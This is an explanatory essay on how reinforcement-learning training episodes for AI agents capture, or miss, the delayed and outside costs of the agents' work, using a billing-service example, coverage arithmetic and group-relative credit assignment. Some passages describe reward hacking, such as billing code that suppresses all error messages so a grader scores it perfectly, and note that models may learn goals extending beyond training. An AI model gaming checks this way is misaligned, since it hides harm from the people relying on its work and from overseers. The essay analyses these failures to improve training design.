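# Will longer training episodes make AI agents answer for the delayed costs of their work?

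## What does it mean for a consequence to fall inside a training episode?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database, that carries out a task over many steps with little human help. Developers train agents in large part by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can reflect only what has happened by the time it is given. If the agent's work causes trouble a month later, or for someone the training setup leaves out, the score stays the same.

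Training attempts used to be short, but some now last hours, and the tasks look more like real jobs. This raises the hope that training can take into account the late and distant bad effects of an agent's work. Whether it can depends on which effects count as part of an attempt, and the field's usual word for one attempt at a task, *episode*, is ambiguous about that.

### The training loop

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research organisation Epoch AI in early 2026, describe a *task* as a prompt that sets an objective and a *grader* that determines how far the agent met it. The *environment* is the set of actions the agent can take and everything those actions affect, such as files, programs and the state of a simulated website. In one of their examples, the environment contains a code repository with a bug, and the grader runs automatic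 tests on the agent's fix. In another, the agent searches a clone of Airbnb for the cheapest two-bedroom listing on given dates. Where no simple check exists, the grader may be a second language model that follows a rubric.

Wolfe's *Agentic RL* describes training as alternating between two steps. First, the current model makes many attempts, each recorded as a *rollout*, and the grader gives each outcome a numerical score, the *reward*. Then an *update* changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, to make better-rewarded behaviour more likely. An episode, in the ordinary sense, runs from the starting state until the score is final.

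Developers *reset* the environment before each rollout, so every attempt gets its own clean copy, often in a container, which is a sealed-off bundle of software. Agents edit files and change database entries, so if several attempts shared one copy, the errors of one could spoil the rest. Running separate copies can be difficult. Wolfe quotes a project that launched 512 containers in parallel and crashed the software managing them. But the reset also undoes whatever the agent broke, deleted or left half-finished, so no later attempt has to work around it.

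### A billing service

Suppose a company has an agent update its billing service, the program that works out what customers owe and sends the invoices. The update does five kinds of damage:

- It breaks some existing automatic tests. Anyone who runs them finds out in minutes.
- The agent restarts a shared server on which a colleague had unsaved work. The colleague notices within hours.
- A mistake in handling renewal dates leaves some customers without an invoice. The accounts look normal until somebody compares them with the contracts, weeks later.
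- The new code contains a security flaw, which surfaces after years, when an attacker or an auditor comes upon it.
- The service fetches tax rates from an outside supplier, and the new version requests them thousands of times an hour instead of once a day. By the afternoon it has overloaded the supplier's server.

This invented case separates two kinds of cost that are easy to confuse. The security flaw is a *delayed cost*, which falls on the company itself long after the work is done. The overloaded server is an *outside cost*, which falls on somebody else almost at once.

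### Two meanings of "episode"

*Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is whatever natural-seeming unit the designers have chosen to call an episode and reward at the end of, such as a game of chess, a conversation with a user, or one pass at the billing update. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action during which its consequences can affect the training updates. Training can directly punish a model for ignoring what happens within that period, but not for ignoring anything later.

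In his example, training starts on 1 January 2023 and finishes on 1 July 2023. The incentivized episode could last six months at most, because no update to the model depends causally on what its actions lead to more than six months afterwards. It could also be much shorter. The length of any training run limits the incentivized episode in the same way, so a flaw in the billing code that takes three years to surface falls outside the episode in any run that lasts less than three years, whatever its designers call an episode.

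The two notions can differ in either direction. Suppose that each day an agent can take 1 point of reward for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and that the designers call each day an episode. As Carlsmith understands it, plain policy-gradient methods, a basic family of reinforcement learning algorithms, teach the agent to take the point. Some other methods can teach it to give, as Krueger and colleagues found with simple agents. The post *Open Problems with Myopia* gives an example closer to the present subject, in which pressing a button earns 1 point in this episode and loses 10 in the next. Pressing it loses 9 points overall, but training that optimizes each episode separately still rewards it. An agent makes the same trade when it finishes the billing update quickly and leaves the repository in a mess for the next task.

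Designers can also underestimate how far ahead training pushes a model to plan. Language models learn from text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. As Carlsmith understands it, the standard architecture by default also pushes the model to prepare for later tokens, which a designer who called each prediction an episode might miss. That label doesn't settle the question, so he advises looking at the details of the training process and running experiments.

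He adds two qualifications that matter for delayed costs. The first is that a model can acquire goals that extend past the incentivized episode. A model rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes could learn to pursue gold coins over all time, and the two goals may earn the same reward within those ten minutes. By the same reasoning, an agent penalized in training for harms that show within hours may or may not be careful about harms that take years. The reward can't be used to tell which, so someone has to observe how the agents behave.

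The other qualification is that a supervisor with good foresight can penalize an action today for what it will probably cause next year. For example, a reviewer might deduct points for a flaw because it may one day allow a break-in. Carlsmith's definition counts only consequences that have already occurred when the update happens, but he grants that prediction is one way to train for long-run results with short episodes.

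### Four conditions for a cost to count

The definition of the incentivized episode speaks of consequences that *can* affect the updates. Whether a particular cost *does* affect them, and in a way that discourages the action behind it, turns on four conditions:

1. **Timing.** The cost appears before the grader scores the episode.
2. **Place.** It appears somewhere that the environment represents.
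3. **Grading.** The grader detects it and counts it against the agent.
4. **Credit.** The update links it to the action that caused it.

Longer episodes directly help only with timing, and that help is limited because an action taken in the last minute of a ten-hour episode still has only one minute to show its effects. Later steps in the episode also have to encounter the results of the earlier work. In the talk *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work*, Garg (2026), who heads a company that builds training environments, points out that independent tasks can lengthen a rollout without making later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent could spend ten hours on unrelated support tickets after the billing update and never trigger an invoice run. A designer who moved the simulated calendar forward to the end of the month could expose the missing invoices in ten minutes.

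A consequence can fall inside an episode only if the designers have built the part of the world where it happens. A sealed copy of the billing repository contains no colleague, so restarting the server there destroys nobody's work. Requests for tax rates go to a stand-in program that returns an answer and never slows down, so the agent could run for a year in that copy without a complaint from the supplier. Adding the missing parties costs money. Barber and Denain cite around $20,000 for a replica of a website, and one of their interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complex product like Slack, the workplace chat program. Those are replicas of software that the agent is meant to use, and a developer has less reason to pay for a model of the supplier's other customers, whom the agent affects only by accident.

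A harmful consequence can also be visible in the environment without affecting the reward, because nobody wrote a check for it. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions probably pass the same unit tests although some make better engineering trade-offs, so a solution that adds technical debt can still get full marks. Garg gives the example of an agent that repairs a failed deployment by reading the logs, changing the code and triggering a new release. The record of its tool calls shows only that it requested the release. To find out whether the service works, the judge has to inspect the running system, ideally with read-only access so that it can't disturb what it is checking.

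Besides missing costs, weak checks encourage *reward hacking*, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes as models converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward. If the grader for the billing task counts error messages, for example, code that suppresses them all would score perfectly. Training would then favor code that delays the company's discovery of the unbilled customers.

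Once a delayed cost affects the score, the remaining problem is credit assignment, which means tracing the score back to the actions that caused it. Suppose the environment includes customers, the calendar runs to the end of the month, and the grader deducts points for each missing invoice. The agent took several hundred actions, but a single edit to a date function caused the missing invoices. If the update spreads the low score over the whole rollout, it discourages the sensible actions along with the bad one. Wolfe notes that developers often add rewards for intermediate steps to make the feedback finer. A common training method also compares several attempts at the same task, and Barber and Denain point out that the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt gets the same score. If all the attempts contain the same date mistake, the deduction does not distinguish between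 them.

A training version of the billing job might be a four-hour episode that takes place in a sealed copy of the repository and ends with a run of the test suite.

| Harm | When someone can detect it | What the four-hour episode lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tests | Minutes | Nothing: the grader runs the tests |
| Colleague's lost work | Hours | A colleague with work to lose, and a check for it |
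| Unbilled customers | Weeks | Time, customers with contracts, a check on invoices |
| Security flaw | Years | Time, somebody who finds it, a check for flaws |
| Supplier's overloaded server | Hours | The supplier, and a check on its server |

The reward reflects the broken tests but not the other four harms. Lengthening the episode alone would not make it reflect any of those four. In a richer environment, the extra time would matter a good deal for the invoices and perhaps for the flaw.

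### Task horizon and harm horizon

News about "longer tasks" usually refers to the *task horizon*, the length of task an agent can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The best-known figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times human experts on each task, fits a curve that relates those times to the agent's chance of success, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes, and found that task horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's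 Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The task horizon measures difficulty, and it is a poor guide to how long an agent runs. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Garg's example is reformatting a large spreadsheet, which would take days by hand but can be done with one short script. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's tasks are also mostly tidy, with clear criteria for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons, estimated from models' general benchmark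 scores, with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

The *harm horizon* is the time from an action until somebody can detect the harm it causes. It is measured in calendar time, so a faster agent doesn't shorten it. Customers' contracts, for example, renew on the same dates however fast the agent works. The harm horizon does depend on who is looking and with what tools. The flaw in the billing code has a harm horizon of years under the company's ordinary checks, but only an afternoon if a good security reviewer reads the code.

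A working week is less impressive here than it sounds when we compare the two horizons. If an agent works at, for illustration, five times human speed, it finishes a forty-hour task in eight hours. By then the colleague has probably noticed the missing work, but the invoices are still weeks away.

### Will training catch up?

One view is that longer training episodes will make agents answer for delayed costs. Barber and Denain found that people who build and buy environments are increasingly interested in longer tasks and in coding environments that include the tools engineers really use. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, suggest that agents embedded in real environments could learn to recognize unintended consequences and adjust. Growth rates also support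 this view. If the assumed five-fold speed holds, the task horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, and training episodes run as long as the hardest tasks the agent can do, episodes would reach four weeks in a little under two years, long enough to include a monthly billing cycle. Training may also not need to cover every harm if the carefulness agents learn from the harms it does cover carries over to the rest.

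The opposite expectation is that harms will keep appearing after training episodes end, even as episodes get longer. An agent that can do a week's work gets bigger jobs, and a redesigned billing system can go wrong in slower and less visible ways than a small repair. Training also removes mistakes that reduce reward, so the remaining mistakes tend to be those that show up late or elsewhere. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Agents' skill at producing work that passes its checks could therefore grow faster than their care about what happens afterwards.

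Carlsmith's ceiling gives this second view some support, whatever the growth rates. To train on the real three-year consequences of a billing update, a developer has to wait three years before adjusting the model, and by then would want to train a different one. For harms that slow, the optimists need something other than longer episodes, such as a simulated calendar, a grader that predicts well, or carefulness that generalizes. The supplier's server was in trouble by the afternoon, so to cover that harm they need someone to include the supplier in the training environment.

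## How long are training episodes now, and what limits them?

The longest training episodes with published figures last hours, not days. *QWENGYRE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba trains its Qwen models to build a whole software repository from a written specification. A separate model scores the code using independently written tests. Attempts by a model with 122 billion parameters averaged 1.93 hours. Alibaba's flagship model, about twenty times the size, used about 700,000 tokens per attempt. Among tasks with complete timing records, 61.1% took at least four hours with the flagship, compared with 9.5% with the smaller model.

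Those percentages make the episodes look longer than they were, because each task is timed until the slowest of its 16 attempts finishes. The flagship's times also cluster near the time limit, so for many tasks the limit rather than the work determined the episode's length.

In *KLONG* (2026), Liu, Ma and colleagues, a group from five universities, trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce machine learning papers by reading the paper, writing the code and running the experiments. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, so they judged training on whole attempts infeasible. Instead, they cut every attempt off at a time limit, scored the work done so far, and raised the limit at each new stage of training. The staged training added 6.67 points to the model's average score on a benchmark of such reproductions.

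Many episodes are much shorter than either of these. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) timed a small model as it learned to fix bugs in existing code. A complete cycle of attempts, scoring and one update took about six minutes.

None of these three papers describes an episode that lasts days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could be running longer ones without publishing the details. They would still face the limits below, though a larger budget eases some much more than others.

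### Waiting for the slowest attempt

Alibaba's system uses *group-relative training*, which scores several attempts at the same task and reinforces each according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. The average can't be computed until every attempt has a score, so fifteen finished attempts may have to wait for the sixteenth. With the smaller model, the average attempt took 1.93 hours, but the average task took 2.96 hours.

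Long episodes make stragglers worse because an attempt consists of hundreds of sequential steps, and small differences in speed add up. Environments also break. Gao and colleagues found that the average cycle lengthened from 366 seconds to 513 when an environment failed to start properly, which happened about once every ten cycles in production.

Waiting wastes time on the GPUs, the chips that both run the agents and compute the updates. In one common arrangement, all the chips run agents and then switch to training together, so those that finish early wait for the last attempt. In another, the developer permanently splits the chips into two pools, and the training pool sits idle until enough attempts have finished. QwenGyre moves chips to training a few at a time while the rest keep serving the agents that are still working. It completed 48 updates of the flagship in 75.4 hours, compared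 with 91.5 hours when all the chips switched together and 134.6 hours with the permanent split.

That large saving comes from using the waiting time better, but the agents still take as long as before. In one test with the smaller model, the update computation fitted within the time the agents were running anyway, with about a fifth of that time to spare, so faster updates would not have saved any time.

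### Why more chips do not buy longer episodes

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each update uses fresh attempts by the model that the previous update produced. The updates then have to happen one after another, and the episode length sets the pace:

| Length of each episode | Time for 48 updates, one after another |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 days |
| 3 days | 144 days |
| 4 weeks | 192 weeks, or about 3 years and 8 months |

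The billing agent from the previous section would need roughly four weeks to reach a real invoice run. Buying more chips allows more attempts per update, but each attempt still takes just as long.

Developers partly get around this by starting the next batches of attempts before the current batch has finished. Alibaba updated its flagship model every 94 minutes on average this way, although most of the model's tasks took over four hours. The drawback is *staleness*, meaning that by the time an attempt is used for training, the model has already changed and the attempt reflects an older version's behavior.

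If episodes last *L* hours and the developer wants an update every *I* hours, about *L*/*I* batches have to be in progress at once, and each batch is about *L*/*I* − 1 updates out of date when it is used. Wang and colleagues compared versions of the smaller model at an average staleness of 1 or 1.5 updates. With three-day episodes and an update every two hours, 36 batches would be in progress and staleness would be about 35 updates. In a run of 48 updates, most of the training would be over before the model learned from any attempt by an improved version of itself.

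Training algorithms can correct for some staleness. For each token in an old attempt, they divide the probability the current model gives it by the probability the older model gave it, and weight the token's effect on the update by that ratio. When the models have drifted apart, these ratios become extreme and the updates unreliable. QwenGyre therefore caps the weight of any single token at 5. It also ignores a whole attempt if the current model has already moved far enough in the direction the reward would push it. For a well-scored attempt, this takes an average ratio of only just above 1.005 (a geometric mean over the tokens). Older attempts are more likely to hit such limits.

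Staleness is a particular problem when harm is delayed. If a careless database change takes three days to cause trouble, the model may have stopped making such changes by the time it is penalized. Any bad habit it has learned in the meantime will go unpenalized for another three days.

Carlsmith's ceiling also applies to these runs. The flagship's 48 updates took a little over three days, so a consequence that took longer than that to appear could not have influenced them, no matter how Alibaba had arranged its chips.

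### Fewer scores for the same computation

Each update in the repository-building runs uses 32 tasks with 16 attempts each, or 512 attempts. The attempts average 1.93 hours, so an update takes about 990 hours of agent running time and produces 512 scores. If each attempt lasted three days, a single update would take almost 37,000 hours, or a little over four years of running time spread across many machines. The same running time would be enough for about 37 updates with the shorter attempts. To choose the longer episodes, a developer would have to believe that they teach something quite valuable.

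The score also becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks and found this pattern throughout. They found that researchers respond by scoring intermediate steps. This helps an agent learn to finish long tasks, but it may do little for delayed costs. A score given at step 51 for step 50 can only reflect what a grader sees or predicts at that point, when the date-handling mistake in the billing code would still look fine.

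The computing cost of a long episode depends on how much of it the agent spends working. An agent that works for three days generates tokens for three days. If it works for four hours and the environment runs by itself for the rest of the three days, the extra time costs little more than keeping the simulated computer running. So a company with a large budget could probably afford to let environments run on before scoring them. But its training would still be slow or rely on stale data, unless the environment has a simulated clock that can skip the wait.

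### Losing track of earlier work

A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its *context window*, and a long episode exceeds that limit. The *harness*, the software that runs the agent's tools and passes the results back to the model, handles this through *compaction*, in which the model summarizes the work so far and continues from the summary.

Wang and colleagues trace one attempt to build a Python toolkit for data analysis with nine packages, which took 636 requests to the model. The main agent gave parts of the job to sub-agents, one of which stopped before finishing. Later, a run of 259 tests had no failures, but a separate check could not find four of the packages. The main agent then assigned the missing work to another sub-agent.

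This is the kind of benefit people hope for from longer episodes. The agent ran into a fault from earlier in the attempt while it could still do something about it. If the episode had ended when the tests passed, and the grader had relied on those tests, the missing packages would not have lowered the agent's score.

Compaction can weaken the effect because a summary may leave out an early decision. The agent may then run into the damage hours later with no record of what caused it. Compaction also complicates the update. The attempt above produced ten separate histories, counting those before and after each summary and those of the sub-agents. QwenGyre trains on at most five histories per attempt and gives priority to the main agent's. Training on five worked about as well as training on all of them and cut the time spent computing updates by a quarter, while training on only one gave lower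 scores. The limit is sensible, but work that appears only in the discarded histories gets no direct correction. If a sub-agent made the billing mistake in one of those histories, training would not directly penalize the edit that caused the low score.

### When time runs out

What an agent learns from a timeout depends on whether the attempt still gets a score. QwenGyre treats two cases differently.

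If the agent itself runs out of time, the evaluator scores whatever is in the workspace, and training uses that score. This happened in 6.25% of the smaller model's attempts. Wang and colleagues reason that giving every unfinished attempt the same failing score would hide the difference between nearly finished attempts and barely started ones.

There is also an overall time budget, which has to cover the scoring as well, including any retries after the evaluator fails. If that budget runs out before there is a valid score, the system discards the attempt. Only 0.87% of the smaller model's attempts ended this way. The flagship ran into the overall limit much more often, even though Alibaba had given it more time: in 38.2% of the timed tasks, the slowest of the attempts hit it. (The share of all attempts must be lower, since a task counts here if its slowest attempt timed out.)

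The model learns nothing about the consequences of its actions from a discarded attempt, and attempts may not be discarded at random. Suppose the billing agent breaks the build in its first half hour and spends the rest of the episode working around the damage. The attempts in which this early carelessness wastes the most time also leave the least time for scoring. Training could therefore lose some of the best evidence against the careless action, whereas a score of zero would at least have counted against it.

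The staged time limits in *KLONG* create a different gap, because the early stages end before some costs appear. If a twelve-hour task has a two-hour limit, training covers roughly the first sixth of it and rewards a shortcut that saves time in the first hour but causes trouble in the eighth. Later stages can correct this once their limit extends past the eighth hour, but by then the earlier stages have rewarded the shortcut for some time.

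A shared time limit also creates a queue for judging. Liu and colleagues found that when most attempts stopped together at the two-hour mark, the machines that run the agents stood idle while the attempts were judged. They therefore started the next round's attempts during the judging and carried unfinished ones over into the following round. An attempt that carries over can contain the work of two versions of the model, which makes it a little harder to tell which version's behaviour the score describes.

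### Human hours and clock hours

Task horizons measure how long tasks take a person, so reports about them can make training episodes seem much longer than they are. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person around five hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was around 12 hours. By November 2026, the best models had reached the working week that Faisal reports.

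The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that its task suite at the time gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. One reason is that, in January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The November update added much longer tasks, as Newsroom America reports, but its title still describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the differences between individual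 people. With an error of that size, a horizon estimated at 40 hours could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

Even a perfectly measured horizon counts human working time. The people METR times are new to the project, so someone who knows the code well would often need less time. Agents also work faster than people, which METR attributes largely to taking fewer actions, because agents can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. At five times human speed, an agent finishes a "16-hour" task in 3 hours and 12 minutes, so any harm from its first edit has at most that long to appear before the agent stops.

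The previous section's forecast that episodes would reach four weeks in a little under two years assumed that the agent would stay five times as fast as a person. If its speed instead doubles once for every two doublings of the task horizon, the clock time of the hardest tasks would double every 7.2 months rather than every 3.6, and episodes would take nearly four years to reach four weeks. Developers also have good reason to use the extra speed for more updates per week and keep episodes at their current length.

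## How much of a delayed cost reaches the action that caused it?

Some delayed costs appear even within a short episode, because delays vary. A deleted file might break a program within minutes or not be missed for a week. *Coverage* is the share of delayed cost that appears before the grader scores the episode. A simple model suggests that a developer can often increase coverage more by waiting before scoring than by having the agent work longer.

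Coverage gets a cost only as far as the score. The remaining step, credit assignment, turns out to be at least as hard.

### A model of coverage

The model is an illustration with invented delays, not a result from the literature. It makes three assumptions:

- The agent works for *T* hours and is equally likely to take a harmful action at any moment.
- The delay before the harm appears is random and follows an exponential distribution with mean *m*. This means that a harm still hidden after a week is as likely to surface in the next hour as it was at the start.
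- After the agent stops, the environment keeps running for *S* hours before the grader scores the episode. These *S* hours are the *observation period*.

An action taken at time *t* leaves *T* − *t* + *S* hours for its harm to appear. The chance that the harm appears in that time is 1 − e^(−(*T* − *t* + *S*)/*m*). Averaging over all values of *t* from 0 to *T* gives the coverage:

*C* = 1 − (*m*/*T*) × e^(−*S*/*m*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/*m*))

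| Average delay (*m*) | Agent works (*T*) | Environment then runs on (*S*) | Coverage (*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 0 | 4% |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 0 | 37% |
| 24 hours | 72 hours | 0 | 68% |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 24 hours | 65% |
| 30 days | 24 hours | 0 | 1.6% |

When the episode length *T* is much shorter than the average delay *m* and there is no observation period, coverage is roughly *T* divided by 2*m*. Doubling a short episode therefore doubles its coverage, but that coverage was very low to begin with.

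Adding observation time after a task often raises coverage more than adding working time. A two-hour task followed by 24 hours of observation has 65% coverage. If the agent worked for all 26 hours, coverage would be 39%, and it would have to work for about 63 hours to reach 65%. The observation period gives every action another 24 hours for its costs to appear, whereas extra working time adds new actions that have little time left before the episode ends. Idle time also takes little computation, though it still slows training or makes its data stale. The extra day reveals nothing unless something happens during it, such as a customer logging in or a scheduled job running.

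Coverage is also much higher for early actions than for late ones, which the average doesn't show. In the 72-hour episode, it is about 95% for an action in the first hour and 2% for one in the last. This is a problem because agents often finish a job by putting their work into effect. The billing agent would release its new version at the end, when a mistake has the least time to show. Observing for another 24 hours after the episode would raise coverage for the final hour from 2% to 64%.

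Coverage depends only on the ratios *T*/*m* and *S*/*m*. If episodes grow from 2 hours to 24 while the average delay grows from 24 hours to 12 days, coverage without an observation period stays at 4%. So longer episodes don't improve coverage if the bigger jobs inside them cause harms that take proportionally longer to appear. Whether real delays grow this way is an empirical question.

A single average delay can also mislead. Suppose half the harms take an hour on average and the other half take 30 days. A 24-hour episode covers 96% of the quick harms and 1.6% of the slow ones, or 49% overall. A developer who saw the reward reflect half of all harm might think training was going fairly well, even though the reward missed almost all of the slow harms. Some harms also appear on a set date instead of gradually. The missing invoices can't show up until the invoice run, and then they all show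 up at once.

### Rare harms on a fixed budget

Serious harms may be rare as well as slow. Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 hours of agent work, and the agent takes a seriously harmful action about once every 1,000 hours, however that work is divided into episodes. The developer should expect ten such actions in total. With an average delay of 24 hours, three designs compare as follows:

| Design | Separate scores | Harmful actions | Harms that appear before scoring |
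|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours of work | 5,000 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 50 hours of work | 200 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 2 hours of work, then 24 hours of observation | 5,000 | 10 | 6.5 |

Longer episodes make more of the harm visible but leave only 200 scores for detecting it. Each score lowered by the harm covers 50 hours of actions and also varies for many other reasons. Two harmful actions in the same episode share one score. Short episodes with an observation period avoid this problem, at least in the model.

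The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful for some harms. For example, an agent may forget an early decision after summarizing its history. This can happen only in a long job, so a developer who trained only on short jobs would never see it.

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that training on final outcomes alone can suffice for long-horizon agents. Each update it describes uses 2,880 rollouts, with 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks. If each attempt took two hours, an update of that size would contain about six of the harmful actions assumed above. At 4% coverage, one of those actions would become visible about every four updates.

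The way developers collect attempts can remove some of this evidence. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a command line. To avoid waiting for slow attempts, the system launches about 560, keeps the first 512 to finish and cancels the rest. The cancelled attempts come disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task. A harm that mostly occurs in slow, difficult jobs would be rarer still in the attempts it keeps.

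### Eight successful attempts

Suppose a cost does appear in time and the grader deducts points for it. In group-relative training, the method behind the Qwen runs, an attempt's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average. A negative advantage makes the attempt's actions less likely in future.

Eight attempts at the billing job might all succeed and earn a score of 1, but two also delete a colleague's files, so the grader deducts 0.3 from each of those two. The average is then 0.925, which gives the two careless attempts an advantage of −0.225 and the six careful ones +0.075. Many versions of the method also divide by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.13, which gives −1.73 and +0.58. Either way, training discourages the deletion, as intended.

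If all eight attempts delete the files, every score is 0.7, the average is 0.7 and every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if the colleague notices the deletion only after scoring, because all eight scores are then 1. In either case, the model learns nothing about the deletion. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) states the general condition that these methods work only when rewards vary within the group.

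That condition often fails on hard tasks. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, calculate that if a model solves a task 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 66% of groups. At a 1% success rate, the figure is 92%. The same arithmetic applies to mistakes in successful attempts. If 95% of successful attempts contain a mistake, then in 66% of all-successful groups every attempt contains it, and comparing the attempts can't correct it. Very common mistakes, which most need correcting, are therefore among the hardest for this method to correct.

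With partial coverage, training can also penalize the wrong actions. Suppose all eight attempts make the same harmful edit in the same situation, but by chance the harm appears before scoring in only two. Those two again have advantages of −0.225 and the other six have +0.075. Their effects on the shared edit cancel out, because 2 × 0.225 equals 6 × 0.075. The update instead discourages whatever else the two penalized attempts did.

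A careless success can still score above the average and be reinforced. Suppose four attempts fail and score 0, two succeed cleanly and score 1, and two succeed carelessly and score 0.7. The average is 0.425, so the careless successes have an advantage of +0.275. Training makes the deletion more likely, though it reinforces the clean successes more strongly. On tasks that the agent often fails, a deduction therefore has to be large to discourage carelessness.

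Dividing by the standard deviation also loses the size of the cost. *GDPO* (2026) shows that with two attempts per group, scores of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 2. In the group of eight successes, a deduction of 0.03 would give −1.73 and +0.58, the same as a deduction of 0.3. When a cost is the only difference within a group, trivial untidiness is penalized as strongly as a serious loss. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) warns of this danger for small added rewards, because the division cancels the low weight that a designer gave them. A minor penalty for untidiness could therefore dominate training wherever the main scores are tied.

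This stretching helps when a harm is rare. *Explore More, Drift Less* shows that a lone success in a group of *n* gets an advantage of √(*n* − 1). With the signs reversed, the same result covers a lone careless attempt among clean ones. In a group of eight, the careless attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, and each of the others gets +0.38. A rare harm therefore strongly affects the update when it appears, but whether it appears in a given update is largely luck.

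### One score for hundreds of actions

The basic group method gives each attempt a single advantage, which applies to every token the agent wrote. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, reports that agents' attempts typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns and often contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. If a bad tool call on the third turn leads to a penalty, the dozens of good calls after it get the same penalty.

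*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the two errors that follow. Training reinforces useless actions that occur in successful attempts, and it suppresses useful actions that occur in failed ones. Training can also reinforce harmful actions in the same way. If the rest of the billing job goes well enough to outweigh the deduction for missing invoices, training reinforces the faulty edit along with the good actions.

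The model can still learn, because the errors partly cancel over many attempts. Reading the error log occurs in careful and careless attempts alike, so its rewards and penalties tend to balance, while the faulty edit occurs only in penalized attempts and accumulates penalties. But this cancelling takes many comparisons. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal for each action is roughly 100 times noisier than when the model gives a single response. Long episodes therefore make the signal noisier and also supply fewer comparisons for the same computation.

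### What happened when the training horizon changed

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of episode length directly. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model to use websites, allowing at most 5, 10 or 20 steps per attempt. Their method trained the model to imitate only the successful attempts.

The agent with 5 steps learned quickly, but its performance fell later in training, and it often stopped too early even when the test allowed far more steps. The agent with 20 steps learned slowly. At first it associated actions such as going back or trying random links with success, because those actions appeared in successful attempts. This is the first error that Huo and colleagues describe. The longer horizon helped on complicated sites that required exploration but made little difference on simple ones.

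In a larger experiment, the untrained model completed 55.8% of tasks on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses real websites. Training with a fixed limit of 10 steps raised this to 59.1%, while a fixed limit of 30 lowered it to 45.2%. The best result, 64.8%, came from starting at 10 steps and raising the limit to 30 during training. The *KLONG* runs similarly raised their time limits in stages.

These episodes are short by current standards, and the experiments measured task success, not harm. The training method also had no penalties, so the agents would have been trained to imitate a successful attempt even if it had a hidden cost. Longer limits left room for more of an action's consequences to appear, but for a good while they made the agents' learning worse. The extra length helped most once the model had learned the basics.

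### Rewarding individual steps

One remedy is to score the work as it proceeds. Hu and colleagues build each training task backwards from a complete, correct solution that the agent never sees. In one task, the agent must turn six months of messy retail records into a clean database. Because the designers know what the data should look like after each stage, a program can compare the agent's files with the correct ones after every turn and score its progress from 0 to 1.

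The reward for a turn is the *change* in that progress score, so it is positive when the agent completes a stage and negative when it destroys finished work. Each action is then judged by the rewards from that turn onwards. If the agent deletes a good table on turn 40, the loss counts against the deletion and the 39 turns before it, but not against any later turn.

With a 9-billion-parameter model, this training raised the average score on a benchmark of computing and mathematics tasks from 0.25 to 0.29. Training on the final result alone left it at 0.25 and used almost twice as much computing time per update. The share of tasks that the model fully solved at least once in five tries rose from 6% to 11%, but the benchmark is small. If it has 18 tasks, which would fit these percentages, the gain is one more task.

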